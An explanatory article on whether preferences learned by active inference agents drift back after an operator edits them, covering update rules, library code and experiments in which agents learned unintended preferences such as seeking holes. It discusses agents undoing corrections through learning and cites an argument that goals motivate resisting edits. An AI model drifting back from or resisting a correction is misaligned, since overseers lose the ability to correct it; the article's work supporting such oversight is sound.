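# Whether learned preferences in active inference agents drift back after an operator edits them

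## How an active inference agent represents and learns what it prefers

Active inference is a framework that treats perception, learning and action as forms of probabilistic inference. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed it to explain how brains work, and researchers now also use it to simulate behaviour in psychiatry and to build artificial agents, including robots. An active inference agent uses a model of its surroundings to infer the state of the world from its observations, and then to choose actions.

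Active inference differs from reinforcement learning mainly in how it handles goals. A reinforcement learning agent receives a numerical reward and learns to collect as much of it as possible. An active inference agent instead has a probability distribution over outcomes and acts to bring about those with high probability. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, stress that this places the goal in the agent rather than in the environment, so two agents can observe the same thing and only one of them may prefer it.

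The goal is a short list of numbers, so an operator can change it by writing new numbers while the agent runs. In some implementations, the agent also learns those numbers from experience and keeps learning after the edit. This learning may cause drift back, meaning that the preferences or the behaviour move back towards what they were before the edit. There appears to be no published experiment in which someone edited a learned preference and then let learning continue, so any answer has to rely on the update equations and on related experiments.

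### The parts of the model

In a simple constructed example, an agent stands at a junction. It will observe outcome H at the end of the left branch and outcome G at the end of the right branch. The agent used to seek H, but its operator wants it to seek G.

Most agents of this kind use a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a model, the world is always in one of a fixed set of states, which the agent cannot see directly, and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* (Nehrer, Laursen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for building these agents, lists five sets of numbers that define the model.

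| Part | What it holds | In the junction example |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood model (A) | Probability of each observation, given the hidden state | The left end always shows H, the right end always shows G |
| Transition model (B) | Probability of the next state, given the current state and action | Turning left always leads to the left end, turning right to the right end |
| Preference distribution (C) | Probability assigned to each outcome, where higher means more preferred | H 0.8, G 0.2 |
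| Initial state prior (D) | Belief about the starting state | Certainly at the junction |
| Habit prior (E) | Probability of each policy, regardless of its expected outcomes | Left 0.5, right 0.5 |

In active inference, a policy is a sequence of actions, such as "left, left, down". (In reinforcement learning, the word means a rule that maps each state to an action.) At the junction, the agent has two policies, each one step long.

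C has the form of a forecast but represents the agent's preferences. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) keeps C separate from the model that generates the agent's predictions. An agent may predict H with near certainty while C favours G, and the agent acts to reduce this mismatch. Rewriting C therefore doesn't change the agent's beliefs about how the world works.

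Modellers often write C as logarithms, and then only the differences between entries matter. In a simulated game where the agent crosses a frozen lake to fetch a frisbee, Sajid and colleagues gave the frisbee a value of 4 and the hole a value of −4 in natural-log units. The difference of 8 makes the frisbee about 3,000 (e⁸) times as probable as the hole under C. A small number on the log scale can therefore represent a very strong preference, which matters when editing one.

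### How the agent chooses

The agent compares policies by their expected free energy. This quantity shares a letter with outcome G, but it takes a policy in brackets, as G(π), and lower is better. Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*, give it as a sum of two terms:

G(π) = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how far the outcomes that the agent expects under a policy depart from the outcomes it prefers. If Q(o|π) is the probability that policy π leads to outcome o, then

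risk = Σ Q(o|π) · ln [ Q(o|π) / C(o) ]

with the sum running over all outcomes. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and it is zero only when they match. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty, or entropy, of observations once the state is known. It is high for places where the agent could see almost anything.

At the junction each policy leads to one outcome for certain and nothing is ambiguous, so G(π) reduces to −ln C(o). Turning left scores −ln 0.8, which is 0.22. Turning right scores −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The policy rule turns the scores into probabilities:

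P(π) ∝ E(π) · exp(−γG(π))

The policy precision γ sets how sharply the agent favours the policy with the better score. With equal habits, the agent turns left 80% of the time when γ = 1 and 94% of the time when γ = 2. If the operator swaps the two entries of C, the agent turns right at those same rates.

The other parts of the model still affect behaviour after such a swap. Suppose the right-hand end were so dim that the agent there registered H or G with equal probability. The risk of turning right would stay at 0.22, but an ambiguity of 0.69 would raise the total to 0.92, and at γ = 1 the agent would turn right only 67% of the time instead of 80%. Habit can have a larger effect. In a well-lit world with an E that gives 0.9 to the left, the edited agent still turns left 69% of the time at γ = 1, even though C now gives G four times the probability of H. At γ = 2 it turns left only 36% of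 the time. So a correct C doesn't guarantee the corresponding behaviour, and how much C counts against habit depends on γ, which the operator may never have checked.

Published versions of the rule vary a little. Chen, Benrimoh and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation*, add a term for how well each policy explains what the agent has already observed. At the junction, before the first move, this term is the same for both policies and cancels out. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, add two novelty terms for agents that are still learning A and B. These terms lower the expected free energy of policies from which the agent expects to learn about its world, so it may visit a place it does not prefer in order to learn from it.

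The shape of C also affects how much the agent learns about its environment. Torresan and colleagues trained agents to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite corner, without telling them how their actions would move them. Some agents had a "hard" preference for a single square at each time step, which amounts to a prescribed route. These agents all reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards, but they learned less about the rest of the grid. Agents that preferred only the final square failed more often but eventually discovered all six shortest routes. An agent's preferences therefore partly determine the experience from which it learns its model.

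### Learning by counting

In most published agents, C changes only when someone edits it. Nehrer and colleagues call prior preferences "immutable", and Torresan and colleagues write that active inference agents generally cannot learn what they should do, though they cite exceptions. But the mathematics does not require C to stay fixed. Chen and colleagues point out that any of the five parts can carry a Dirichlet prior, the usual device for learning in these models.

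A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over distributions: it assigns a weight to every possible version of C. It needs one positive number per outcome, and these numbers behave like counts. *Demonstrating the Continual Learning Capabilities and Practical Application of Discrete-Time Active Inference* (2024) describes them as prior counts that encode how confident the agent is before it sees new data. For preferences they are the preference counts, c. The agent's working estimate of C is usually the mean of the distribution, which is each count divided by the total:

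C_i = c_i / Σc

Learning adds to the count of whatever the agent has just observed:

c ← c + η·o

where o is 1 for the observed outcome and 0 for the others, and η is the learning rate. The rule is simple because of how the Dirichlet is built. Its density is proportional to a product in which each candidate probability C_i appears raised to the power c_i − 1. By Bayes' rule, observing outcome i multiplies that density by C_i, and this raises the exponent by one. With η = 1, adding one to a count is therefore exact Bayesian updating.

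Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, use this update for preferences. Their agent starts with a count of 1 for every outcome, so it has no initial preference. After each episode, it adds the outcomes it observed to the counts and plans the next episode with the updated preferences. The rule has no term for whether an outcome was good. An agent that learns this way comes to prefer outcomes it has often encountered, and its existing preferences partly determine which outcomes those are.

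Numbers show what the size of the total does. Suppose the junction agent had learned counts of 8 for H and 2 for G, and the operator overwrites them with 2 and 8. The total count, K, is 10, and C gives H a probability of 0.2. The agent then observes H once, with η = 1. The counts become 3 and 8, and the probability of H rises to 3/11, or 0.27. Had the operator written 20 and 80 instead, C would have been the same at the moment of the edit, but one observation of H would have moved it only to 21/101, or 0.21. In general one observation raises the probability of the observed outcome by

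η(1 − C_i) / (K + η)

The new observation is one count among K + η, so learning is slow when this total is large. How long an edit lasts depends on the total and on what the agent observes afterwards.

Some implementations plan with the expected logarithm of each probability instead of the mean, so the total count affects behaviour immediately as well as the speed of learning. Counts of 2 and 8 give a log-preference gap of 1.59 between the two outcomes, while counts of 20 and 80 give 1.41. The mean would give 1.39 for both, because the ratio is four to one in each case. The effect is small here and shrinks as the counts grow.

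An agent can also learn C without counting. Paul and colleagues propose a rule that updates the desirability of an observation as a weighted average of its old value and a new value. The new value combines the reward received with the desirability of the next observation. The weight on the new value shrinks on a fixed schedule, so an operator editing such an agent could not slow its learning by writing larger numbers.

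The likelihood model (A), the transition model (B) and the habit prior (E) learn by the same kind of counting as a Dirichlet C. A is a table with a row for each observation and a column for each state. Each observation adds to the cells in its row in proportion to how strongly the agent believes it was in each state. B gains a count for the move from one state to another under the action taken. For E, Chen and colleagues' agent counts the policies it sees itself carry out. In their simulated maze, an agent whose reward was always on the left side formed strong habits for going there, while an agent whose reward moved among all four end points never formed a strong habit in either direction.

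In an agent that learns everything, a single trip to the left adds to the count for H in C. It also strengthens the link in A between the left end and H, the link in B between turning left and arriving there, and the habit in E of turning left. An operator who rewrites C leaves the changes to A, B and E in place.

### Editing a running agent

A runtime edit is a change that an operator makes to the preference parameters while the agent is in use, without retraining it. Changing preferences during use is not unusual. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) gives the example of a model of a person pointing at things on a screen. The model's preferences shift to a new target once the person has selected the old one. The designer planned that change in advance, whereas an operator makes a correction because someone has decided the current preferences are wrong.

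Several authors count explicit preferences as a safety advantage. An active inference agent stores its goal in a separate parameter, whereas nobody can locate the goal in a large neural network, so observers have to infer it from behaviour. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on identifying agency in AI systems, argues that when an active inference agent behaves oddly, the cause must be mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in the model, since the decision rule is always the same. An investigator can examine each separately.

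*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Wen thinks the numerical form is not good enough, because in a complex environment a matrix of preferences is no easier to read than the weights of a neural network. Wen proposes writing A, B, C and D in ordinary language and having a large language model do the reasoning. A preference would be a sentence, such as "Maintain solution parsimony with 95% confidence while satisfying all test cases". Many agents would work in a hierarchy, with human values at the top and preferences passing from higher agents to lower ones. People could read the preferences, tell them apart from the beliefs, and update both.

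Wen also argues that an agent driven to minimise surprise will be more corrigible, meaning more open to correction, because it will respond to corrective feedback. This argument is weak because an agent can reduce surprise either by revising its model or by acting to make its existing expectations come true, and the principle does not require it to revise its model when corrected. Wen's design also allows preferences to change during operation. It starts with seed preferences that include fixed safety constraints, but when prediction errors persist, a higher-level agent creates new agents with different preferences.

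None of this has been tested. Wen describes the work as conceptual and its predictions as hypothetical, and proposes experiments on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Two of the proposed measures bear directly on runtime edits: how agents respond to human feedback mid-task, and how far their preferences drift from the original constraints under pressure to perform. A related proposal, *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), would have agents infer other people's preferences and act on them. It is also conceptual and depends on a capability that, according to the paper, nobody has yet developed.

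The case for explicit preferences is convincing as far as reading and editing them go. An operator can see from C that the agent prefers H, and can change C so that the agent prefers G. But that doesn't establish whether C will still encode a preference for G a thousand observations later.

An agent that accepts an edit to its preferences may still drift back. Drift differs from resistance, in which the agent acts to prevent the edit. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, explains that almost any goal gives an agent a motive to resist, because the goal is less likely to be achieved once the agent stops pursuing it. An agent that drifts does nothing to prevent the edit, but ordinary learning from its observations then moves its preferences or behaviour back towards their old values. The junction agent is a pure case of drift. Its model has no state that represents the operator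 or its own counts, so it cannot plan to protect those counts.

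## Finding out whether an agent's preferences change with experience

An agent's preferences (C) can drift only if its software contains code that changes them, so an operator should look for such code before asking how long a correction will last. The operator needs to know which parameters are learned, what rule updates them and where the data come from.

### What the software libraries update

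pymdp is a Python library for building active inference agents. In the current version, the agent has one method for learning parameters, infer_parameters, which updates the Dirichlet counts behind A and B. It takes a learning-rate multiplier for each, with a default of 1, and has no such setting for C. The tutorial notebooks fit this picture. They turn learning on or off with the options learn_A, learn_B and learn_D, where D is the belief about the starting state, and they supply C as a plain array. An older version of pymdp, built on the NumPy library, has separate update functions for A, B and D. It has none for C, and none for the habit prior either.

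An agent that uses only these functions keeps whatever C the operator writes. But its developers may have added their own update to C, so the operator should search the project's code for every line that assigns a value to it. The operator also has to edit the right copy of the agent. The learning method returns an agent with the new parameters, and if the program now uses that agent, editing an earlier copy will have no effect.

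A quick before-and-after comparison can mislead. In one pymdp tutorial, agents explore a seven-by-seven grid in an "offline" mode that updates parameters only at the end of each 50-step block. Anyone who compared the parameters after 20 steps would see no change and might conclude that the agent doesn't learn. The same tutorial sets every entry of C to zero and leaves preferences out of the planning score. An edit to C in such an agent would last indefinitely without affecting its behaviour.

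ActiveInference.jl, the Julia library that Nehrer and colleagues modelled on pymdp, is similar. Their general account of learning covers the entries of all five parts of the model, including C, but version 0.0.2, from November 2024, implements it only for A, B and D. The library also lets users change the parameters of an existing agent, so an operator can edit C at runtime, and that version's learning code will not alter it afterwards. The library is still under development, so this needs rechecking for later versions.

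The library's update rule has one trap for anyone who extends it to preferences:

new count = ω · old count + η · observation

Nehrer and colleagues call ω a forgetting rate, but it is the fraction of the old count that the agent keeps. The forgetting rate λ is the fraction removed, so ω = 1 − λ. A user who sets ω to 0 to turn off forgetting would erase everything except the latest observation.

Agents built in SPM, a MATLAB package for analysing brain imaging data, need a closer check because its routine spm_MDP_VB_X can learn preferences. Researchers first built tools for simulating active inference agents in SPM. In this routine, a field named with an upper-case letter holds a fixed distribution, and the matching lower-case field holds counts that the agent updates. An agent's preferences are therefore fixed if it has only a field C, but can change if it has a field c.

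In the version of the routine that most modellers seem to use, c follows the ordinary counting rule, except that the routine adds only to entries already above zero. An outcome with a count of zero therefore stays at zero, which matters for protecting an edit.

People often adapt the routine, so an operator should confirm both points in the copy that the agent runs. To test them, the operator can set the agent's counts for three outcomes to 2, 8 and 0, set η to 1, turn forgetting off, let the agent observe each outcome once and then read c again. If the counts are now 3, 9 and 0, the copy updates preferences but skips zero entries. If they are 3, 9 and 1, it updates every entry. If they are unchanged, it does not update preferences at all.

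*Active Inference Tutorial Scripts*, by Smith, Friston and Whyte, adapts SPM's routines for teaching and sets the preferences by hand. In its example task, an agent can win, lose or do neither. One number sets how much the agent dislikes losing and another how much it wants to win. A win at the third time step is worth half as much as a win at the second, so the preference matrix, C, has a column for each time step. An operator who edits one column doesn't change the preferences for the other steps.

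A separate script estimates those two numbers from a person's recorded choices. The agent learns nothing during this process, but the script can still undo an operator's edit. Each time the script tries new values, it rebuilds that part of C from them and overwrites whatever the operator wrote there.

In the scripts, the agent's policy precision γ also changes while C stays fixed. The agent revises γ after a new observation, and raises it if the observation supports the policies that already had the best scores. With the script's example values, γ rises from 1 to about 1.24, and the agent then follows the same preferences more closely. An operator who sees behaviour change after an edit therefore can't assume that C has changed, and would need to check the values in C directly.

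SPM's summary plots don't help much in finding out whether an agent's preferences change. For a series of trials, they show learned habits and learned beliefs about the starting state, but not c, the counts for learned preferences. For the starting state, the plotting code uses the learned counts if they exist and the fixed distribution otherwise. If the planner treats preferences the same way, editing the fixed preferences, C, has no effect while the agent also has c, and the operator has to change c instead.

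### What the preferences learn from

If the agent does learn its preferences, the risk of an edit wearing away depends largely on the source of the data. The agent built by Sajid, Tigas and colleagues learns from the outcomes it observes, so its own behaviour affects its preferences. If the edited junction agent keeps turning left for any reason, such as a strong habit, every visit adds to the count for H, and the correction can wear away without anyone retraining the agent or restoring an old file. The weighted-average rule of Paul and colleagues also learns from the agent's own experience, but there the reward affects the result, so frequent outcomes do not automatically become preferred ones.

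Preferences can instead come from someone else's behaviour. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations from an expert's runs. Given the current observation, the network estimates what the expert would observe next, and the agent treats that estimate as its preference. Making the preference depend on the current observation helps in tasks such as "mountain car", where a car must first move away from its goal to reach it, because a fixed preference for being near the goal would count against that first move.

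The agent then learns to act, with the preference network held fixed. At each step, its reward combines the log-probability of the new observation under the preference network with a bonus for gaining information. A second network learns from these rewards to score each action. Shin and colleagues tested the method on three standard control tasks, averaging over 50 runs. They report that agents using it learned more efficiently than agents given a hand-written goal, where a comparison was possible. The difference was largest in mountain car.

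In this design, the data used to train the agent's preferences never includes its own actions, so the agent cannot restore an old preference by acting on it. The old preference could return if someone retrained the preference network on the same recordings. An operator who wants a lasting change would have to replace or relabel those recordings as well.

Editing such an agent is also harder than editing a C with two entries, because its preferences are spread across the weights of a network. Even a successful edit would not change the agent's behaviour immediately, because the agent picks actions using the second network, which it trained on rewards from the old preference. The agent will go on acting as before until that network has relearned. An operator might mistake this delay for the preference drifting back, even though the edited preference has not changed.

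Another option is to treat the agent's current priorities as hidden, so that it has to infer them from its situation. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) does this with Dynamic Preference Inference, a method that belongs to reinforcement learning rather than active inference proper but uses the same kind of approximate Bayesian inference. The agent has several objectives, with weights that add up to 1. At every step, a neural network takes the last few states and produces a probability distribution over the weights. The agent draws several candidate sets of weights from this distribution and acts on the set with the highest predicted value.

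Cao and colleagues set out to build an agent whose priorities change, so they would consider a preference that stayed fixed a failure. In one of their tasks, an agent waits in a queue for food and has to balance its energy against fairness to the others. In another, it crosses a maze where deadlines can shorten, hazards can spread and energy can become scarce. This agent completed the maze in 59% of episodes, while agents whose priorities had fixed or hand-scheduled weights completed it in about 1% or fewer.

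Such an agent's preferences can be affected by its own past behaviour as well as by outside events, because the states it reads can include its remaining energy and time, which depend partly on what it has just done. The main experiments used a window of three states rather than a running count, so an old observation soon drops out and can matter later only through what the networks learned from it.

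If an operator overwrites the weights directly, the agent infers a new set at the next step and the edit is lost. To make an edit last, the operator would have to hold the weights fixed or change the network that produces them.

The training objective could also favour the old priorities. It treats a set of weights as more plausible when those weights, applied to the returns the agent expects, give a higher total:

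plausibility ∝ prior · exp(β × weighted return)

where β sets how much the return counts. Suppose an agent has two objectives and has become good at the old one, so that it expects a return of 10 from the old objective and 2 from the new one. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in favour of the old objective give a total of 8.4. The operator's weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give 3.6. The prior treats the two sets alike, so with β = 1 the old weights come out about 120 times as plausible (e⁴·⁸).

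Cao and colleagues recognise that simply maximising this total could make the weights unstable or opportunistic, so they add penalties to steady them. But one of these penalties pushes the weights to line up with the returns, to discourage the agent from giving weight to objectives it can't currently achieve. That is sensible when a deadline has made an objective impossible, but unhelpful when an operator has asked for something the agent is still bad at. This follows from the equations, as the experiments did not include an operator's edit.

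### Whether preferences should learn at all

Researchers disagree about whether experience should change an agent's preferences (C). Nehrer and colleagues regard them as fixed, while Sajid, Tigas and colleagues let the agent revise them like any other belief.

*Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, places preferences outside the agent's model of the world, as van Oostrum and colleagues do. Champion and colleagues think the notation has caused confusion, because some authors write P(o) both for the probability of an observation under the agent's model and for the agent's preference for it. An earlier paper by Thomas Parr and Karl Friston equated the two. Champion and colleagues instead separate a forecast, what the agent expects to happen, from a target, what it prefers to happen. The target can in principle vary with the policy, but in most cases it stays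 fixed.

Their distinction creates a difficulty for preference learning. Adding one to a count is exact Bayesian updating only if the observations are drawn from the distribution the agent is learning. This makes sense for A, which describes how states produce observations. But the environment and the agent's actions produce the observations, not C. Observing H is good evidence that H happens at the left end of the junction, but it isn't obviously evidence that the agent should want H.

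A defender of learned preferences could reply that an agent that acts well will mostly observe what it prefers, so its observations carry information about its preferences. The conditions an animal usually meets are also a rough guide to those that keep it alive. Learning may be the only option when nobody can specify a goal in advance, as with the agent of Sajid, Tigas and colleagues.

The reply is much weaker once an operator has corrected the agent. The outcomes the agent observed before the edit came from the preferences the operator has just rejected. If the agent still turns left out of habit, the counting rule treats each H as evidence for preferring H. If C is a target, the operator decides what the agent should prefer, and no later observation counts against that decision. The target view seems better for agents that people need to correct.

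Even a fixed target can shift in effect, depending on where the software stores it. Champion and colleagues describe a version in which the operator sets preferences over hidden states, and the agent uses its likelihood model to work out what these imply for observations:

target for an observation = Σ A(observation | state) · target for the state

with the sum running over all states. Suppose the operator gives the right-hand end of the junction a target of 0.8. If the agent believes that this end always shows G and the left end always shows H, its target for G is also 0.8. If it later learns that the right-hand end shows G only 60% of the time, its target for G falls to 0.48, although nobody has touched the preference itself.

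The same equation limits the targets an operator can set. If the agent believes that each end shows its usual outcome 90% of the time and the other outcome 10% of the time, preferences over states can only produce a target for G between 0.1 and 0.9. An operator should therefore find out whether the software stores preferences over observations or over states and, if over states, whether the agent is still learning A.

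Whichever view of C is right, the exposure of a particular agent depends on its code:

| Implementation | What learns | Exposure of preferences to drift |
|---|---|---|
| pymdp | A and B, and in some versions D | None from the library's own functions |
| ActiveInference.jl 0.0.2 | A, B and D | None from the library's own functions |
| SPM, spm_MDP_VB_X | Parts that the modeller supplies as counts | Exposed if the agent has a field c and the copy in use updates it |
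| Agent of Sajid, Tigas and colleagues | Preference counts, from the agent's own outcomes | Exposed at every update |
| Shin and colleagues | Preference network, from expert recordings, before the agent learns to act | Only if someone trains the preference network again |
| Cao and colleagues | Weights on objectives, from recent states and expected returns | A direct edit to the weights is lost at the next step |

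## What agents that learned their own preferences came to prefer

Agents that count their own outcomes are the most exposed to drift, because every observation changes what they prefer. Noor Sajid and colleagues have run such agents without giving them a goal, to see which preferences they form. One study uses a grid of nine squares, small enough to work out by hand why the agent forms the preferences it does. Another uses a deep neural network in larger worlds that can change. No operator edits anything in either study, but both suggest what a correction would have to overcome.

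### Agents that learned to seek holes

*Active Inference*, by Sajid, Ball and colleagues, uses a three-by-three version of FrozenLake, a simulated game in which an agent crosses ice to fetch a frisbee. The squares are numbered from 1 at the top left to 9 at the bottom right, and the agent starts on square 1. The frisbee lies on square 6 and a hole on square 8, or the other way round. Both are three moves from the start, and the agent cannot leave either once it arrives. An episode lasts at most 15 moves. The agent observes its position and a score, which is positive at the frisbee, negative in the hole and neutral elsewhere.

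In the runs that tested preference learning, "positive" and "negative" were only labels. The agent began with a preference count of 1 for every outcome and learned by the counting rule. The researchers simulated this 10 times. Some agents fell into the hole early, kept observing themselves there and came to prefer it. Others kept reaching the frisbee and came to prefer that. Sajid, Ball and colleagues say some agents came to prefer holes because nothing made holes unattractive and the agents met them first.

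A hypothetical calculation shows how quickly this can happen. The agents learned a separate preference for each time step. Suppose an agent reaches the hole at the fourth step, with a learning rate (η) of 1. Its three counts for that step start at 1, and the fall raises the count for the negative score to 2. The preference distribution (C) now gives the hole a probability of 1/2 and the frisbee 1/4. The same thing happens at every later step, because the agent is still in the hole. The agent compares policies by adding up expected free energy over the steps it is planning for, so the hole's advantage counts once per step. If the agent plans for four steps in the hole, and policy precision (γ) is 1, a single fall makes the path to the hole 16 times (2⁴) as probable as the path to the frisbee, and five falls make it about 1,300 times (6⁴) as probable.

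To make this agent seek the frisbee, an operator would have to edit every time step at which it had learned something. Suppose the agent has fallen into the hole five times, and the operator swaps the counts for the hole and the frisbee at the fourth step only. That step now favours the frisbee by 6 to 1, but the next three steps each still favour the hole by 6 to 1, so the agent remains 36 times as likely to head for the hole as for the frisbee. Someone who checked only the edited column would think the edit had been made correctly and might blame later learning for the agent's behaviour.

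Agents still went to the hole when they learned about the lake as well as their preferences. Sajid, Ball and colleagues first ran 15 simulations in which the agent had no preferences and learned only its likelihood model (A), starting from a count of 5 for every entry. It explored efficiently, visiting no square twice on its first route, and it kept finding new routes in later episodes. In another 10 simulations, agents learned both A and their preferences (C). At first every square was worth a visit, because the agent could learn something there. But the agent was also learning what it preferred, and after five trials it went straight to the hole.

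The paper is not quite consistent about this last result. In the main account, the agent hides in holes, but in the description of the plotted preferences, it prefers safe squares for three steps and then the goal. In both versions, the agent came to prefer the place where it kept ending up. The paper shows individual routes and plots of the counts, but does not report how many of the 10 runs produced agents that sought out holes. It demonstrates that the counting rule can create a preference that no designer would choose, but not how often this happens.

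An agent whose flat preferences (C) could not change also had no reason to favour the frisbee over the hole. It reached the frisbee in 44% of episodes and kept exploring, averaging 8.67 moves per episode. Starting with a flat C was therefore not enough to produce hole-seeking, and the difference came from letting the agent update C. An operator who resets an agent's preferences to an even distribution to make it neutral will succeed only if C then stays fixed. With counts as low as those in this experiment, the first few outcomes after the reset would strongly affect what the agent came to prefer.

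Sajid, Ball and colleagues consider an active inference agent successful if it learns a consistent set of behaviours and keeps to it, whatever a designer might have wanted, so they do not regard the hole-seekers as failures. They concede that for someone with a task in mind it is "clearly undesirable for agents to develop ulterior motives". An operator making a correction is in that position. By their definition, though, an agent that drifted back to holes after the correction and stayed there would count as successful.

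### Disliking the old goal is not enough

The same paper includes an experiment on fixed preferences that is relevant to how an operator should write a correction. Sajid, Ball and colleagues ran 100 agents for 100 episodes each, with the frisbee always in the same place, and varied what the agents liked and disliked. Agents that preferred the frisbee and were indifferent to the hole scored 99.5 out of 100 and took about three moves. Adding a dislike of the hole made almost no difference.

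Agents that disliked the hole but had no preference for the frisbee scored zero. They knew that the hole was on square 6 or square 8 but could find out which only by visiting one of them, so they avoided both and moved about until the episode ended.

An operator might naturally correct an agent by marking down the outcome it should stop pursuing. If the agent is unsure where that outcome lies, and the operator has not marked anything else up, the agent may also avoid the intended goal. In an agent that learns C, the counting rule would make this worse, because each aimless episode would supply up to 15 neutral scores and the agent would come to prefer wandering. Nobody has tested this combination, but the prediction follows from the two results together.

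### What happened when the goal moved

Accumulated counts also affect how quickly an agent can change its behavior. Sajid, Ball and colleagues compared active inference with reinforcement learning by having agents play 500 episodes in which the frisbee and the hole swapped places at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451. They repeated this 200 times, and did the same with a frisbee that stayed in place.

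The experiments included two kinds of reinforcement learner, Q-learning and a Bayesian learner. Q-learning keeps an estimate of how good each move is from each square. One version made a random move 10% of the time, and the other began with random moves and gradually stopped making them. The Bayesian learner keeps counts of what it has found, starting at 1, and plans using samples drawn from the distributions those counts define. The active inference agent had a hidden variable with two values, or contexts, one for each arrangement of the frisbee and the hole. This agent preferred the frisbee throughout, and a version without preferences served as a baseline.

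| Agent | Average score, frisbee stays put | Average score, frisbee moves |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 97.79 | 66.08 |
| Q-learning, random moves phased out | 80.44 | 65.13 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Active inference | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |

When the frisbee first moved, the scores of all the agents except the baseline fell to zero. The reinforcement learners did badly for about the next 40 episodes, while the active inference agent recovered after one. Its average of 98.90 is what we would expect if it failed once after each of the five swaps and had an even chance of failing the first episode.

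The Bayesian learner needed more episodes after each successive swap, which Sajid, Ball and colleagues attributed to its accumulated counts. Its score amounts to about 178 failed episodes out of 500, or about 36 per swap. For example, suppose a simpler learner keeps one count of visits to square 6 where it found the frisbee and another of visits where it did not, both starting at 1. After 20 successes, the counts are 21 and 1, and it needs 20 failures to bring its estimate back to 50%, whereas after 200 successes it needs 200 failures.

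According to the paper, the Q-learner with 10% random moves adapted fairly quickly because it had to revise only the values of particular moves. The averages barely support this, since 66.08 for the Q-learner is close to 64.39 for the Bayesian learner and the confidence intervals overlap. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for any ranking of the relearners than for the claim that inferring a swap is faster than relearning.

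The active inference agent adapted quickly because its designers had built both possible frisbee locations into its model, so it only had to infer which arrangement now held. Suppose it is 99% sure of the old arrangement, and a negative score on square 6 has a probability of 0.001 under the old arrangement and 0.999 under the new one. One such score raises its belief in the new arrangement from 1% to 91%. The Bayesian learner had no variable for the frisbee's location. Sajid, Ball and colleagues acknowledge that it might have done as well with one, so the result is stronger evidence about the effect of that variable than about active inference in general.

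C stayed fixed in this test, so it measured how the agent revised its beliefs about the world, not how it responded to a preference edit. But preference counts accumulate in the same way as the Bayesian learner's counts, so an operator who tried to correct an experienced agent by repeatedly showing it the right outcome would face the same slow reversal. Overwriting the counts avoids that delay. If the operator instead used the context variable to store the correction alongside the old preferences, an agent that could switch to the correction after one observation might also switch back after one.

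### Preferences formed in stable and changing worlds

The results from the nine-square lake don't show whether the same thing happens in an agent that perceives its world through a neural network. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues built such an agent. Their preference-learning mechanism, Pepper, uses the counting rule. They first trained a network to model the environment, then froze its weights so that only the preferences could change over the next 50 episodes. They ran the agent without a reward on a frozen lake and in a simulated three-dimensional world. To test the effect of a changing environment, they used five levels of volatility, from a map that stayed the same to one that changed at every step.

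When the map stayed the same, the agents developed precise preferences, meaning that C put most of its probability on a few possibilities. They acted to satisfy these preferences and explored less as a result. In volatile environments, the agents stayed uncertain about what they preferred and kept exploring. Because the network's weights were frozen, these differences in behaviour must come from the learned preferences. Agents with frozen weights also cannot return to old behaviour by relearning their likelihood model (A) or transition model (B).

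One learned preference was for grey walls. The designers had not asked for it, and it had no obvious benefit for the agent. The counting rule makes it unsurprising, since walls are hard to avoid in an enclosed space. But it is harder to anticipate than the hole-seekers' preference, which was for something the designers had labelled. An operator who checks C only for the outcomes that matter to the task could miss it.

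An operator may also have difficulty finding the preference to edit. Pepper learns preferences over unnamed categories that the network has formed itself. Before an operator could lower the agent's preference for grey walls, somebody would have to work out which categories stood for them. The operator can still edit the numbers in C but, unlike with the three scores in the small lake, cannot simply read off what each one means.

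The volatility results suggest that an edit would be more likely to last in a stable world than in a volatile one. In a stable world, an edited agent that could satisfy its new preference would tend to keep doing so. In a volatile world, it would also observe many things it had not sought out. Take the junction agent after its correction, with counts of 2 for H and 8 for G, and suppose it now observes H and G equally often whatever it does. After 20 observations the counts are 12 and 18, and the probability of H has risen from 0.2 to 0.4. After 200 they are 102 and 108, and the probability is 0.49. The agent is then nearly indifferent between H and G, but the probability of H would not return to its old value of 0.8 unless the agent observed H more often than G.

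At that point C looks much like the C of a new agent with counts of 1 and 1, but it changes far more slowly because its counts add up to more. An operator has to see the counts to tell the two agents apart.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues also tried a sliding window, in which only the last five episodes shaped the preferences. An agent with this window unlearned its preference for one category and came to prefer another. Of their experiments, this one comes closest to showing a learned preference being replaced, but the agent's own experience caused the change, and nobody had edited the preference it lost.

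A window removes the observations that supported an edited agent's old preference, which helps if the operator left any of them in place, but it can also remove the correction. If the software treats the operator's numbers as part of the recent record, they drop out after five episodes, however large they were. If it keeps them as a permanent starting point and adds the window on top, they stay but may count for little. With episodes of 100 steps and a learning rate of 1, the window would hold 500 observations, and an edit with a total count (K) of 10 would contribute about 2% of the counts. The word "window" covers both arrangements, so which one applies depends on the code.

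Sajid, Tigas and colleagues warn that their method, Pepper, gives up the designer's means of control. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer steers the agent by choosing the reward, but Pepper has no reward. Editing the preferences at runtime looks like a way to regain some of that control, since they are still numbers that someone can overwrite. Sajid and colleagues did not try this in their experiments, so their results don't show whether it would work or how strong an intervention would have to be to outlast later learning.

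### A later study that rewrites preferences during use

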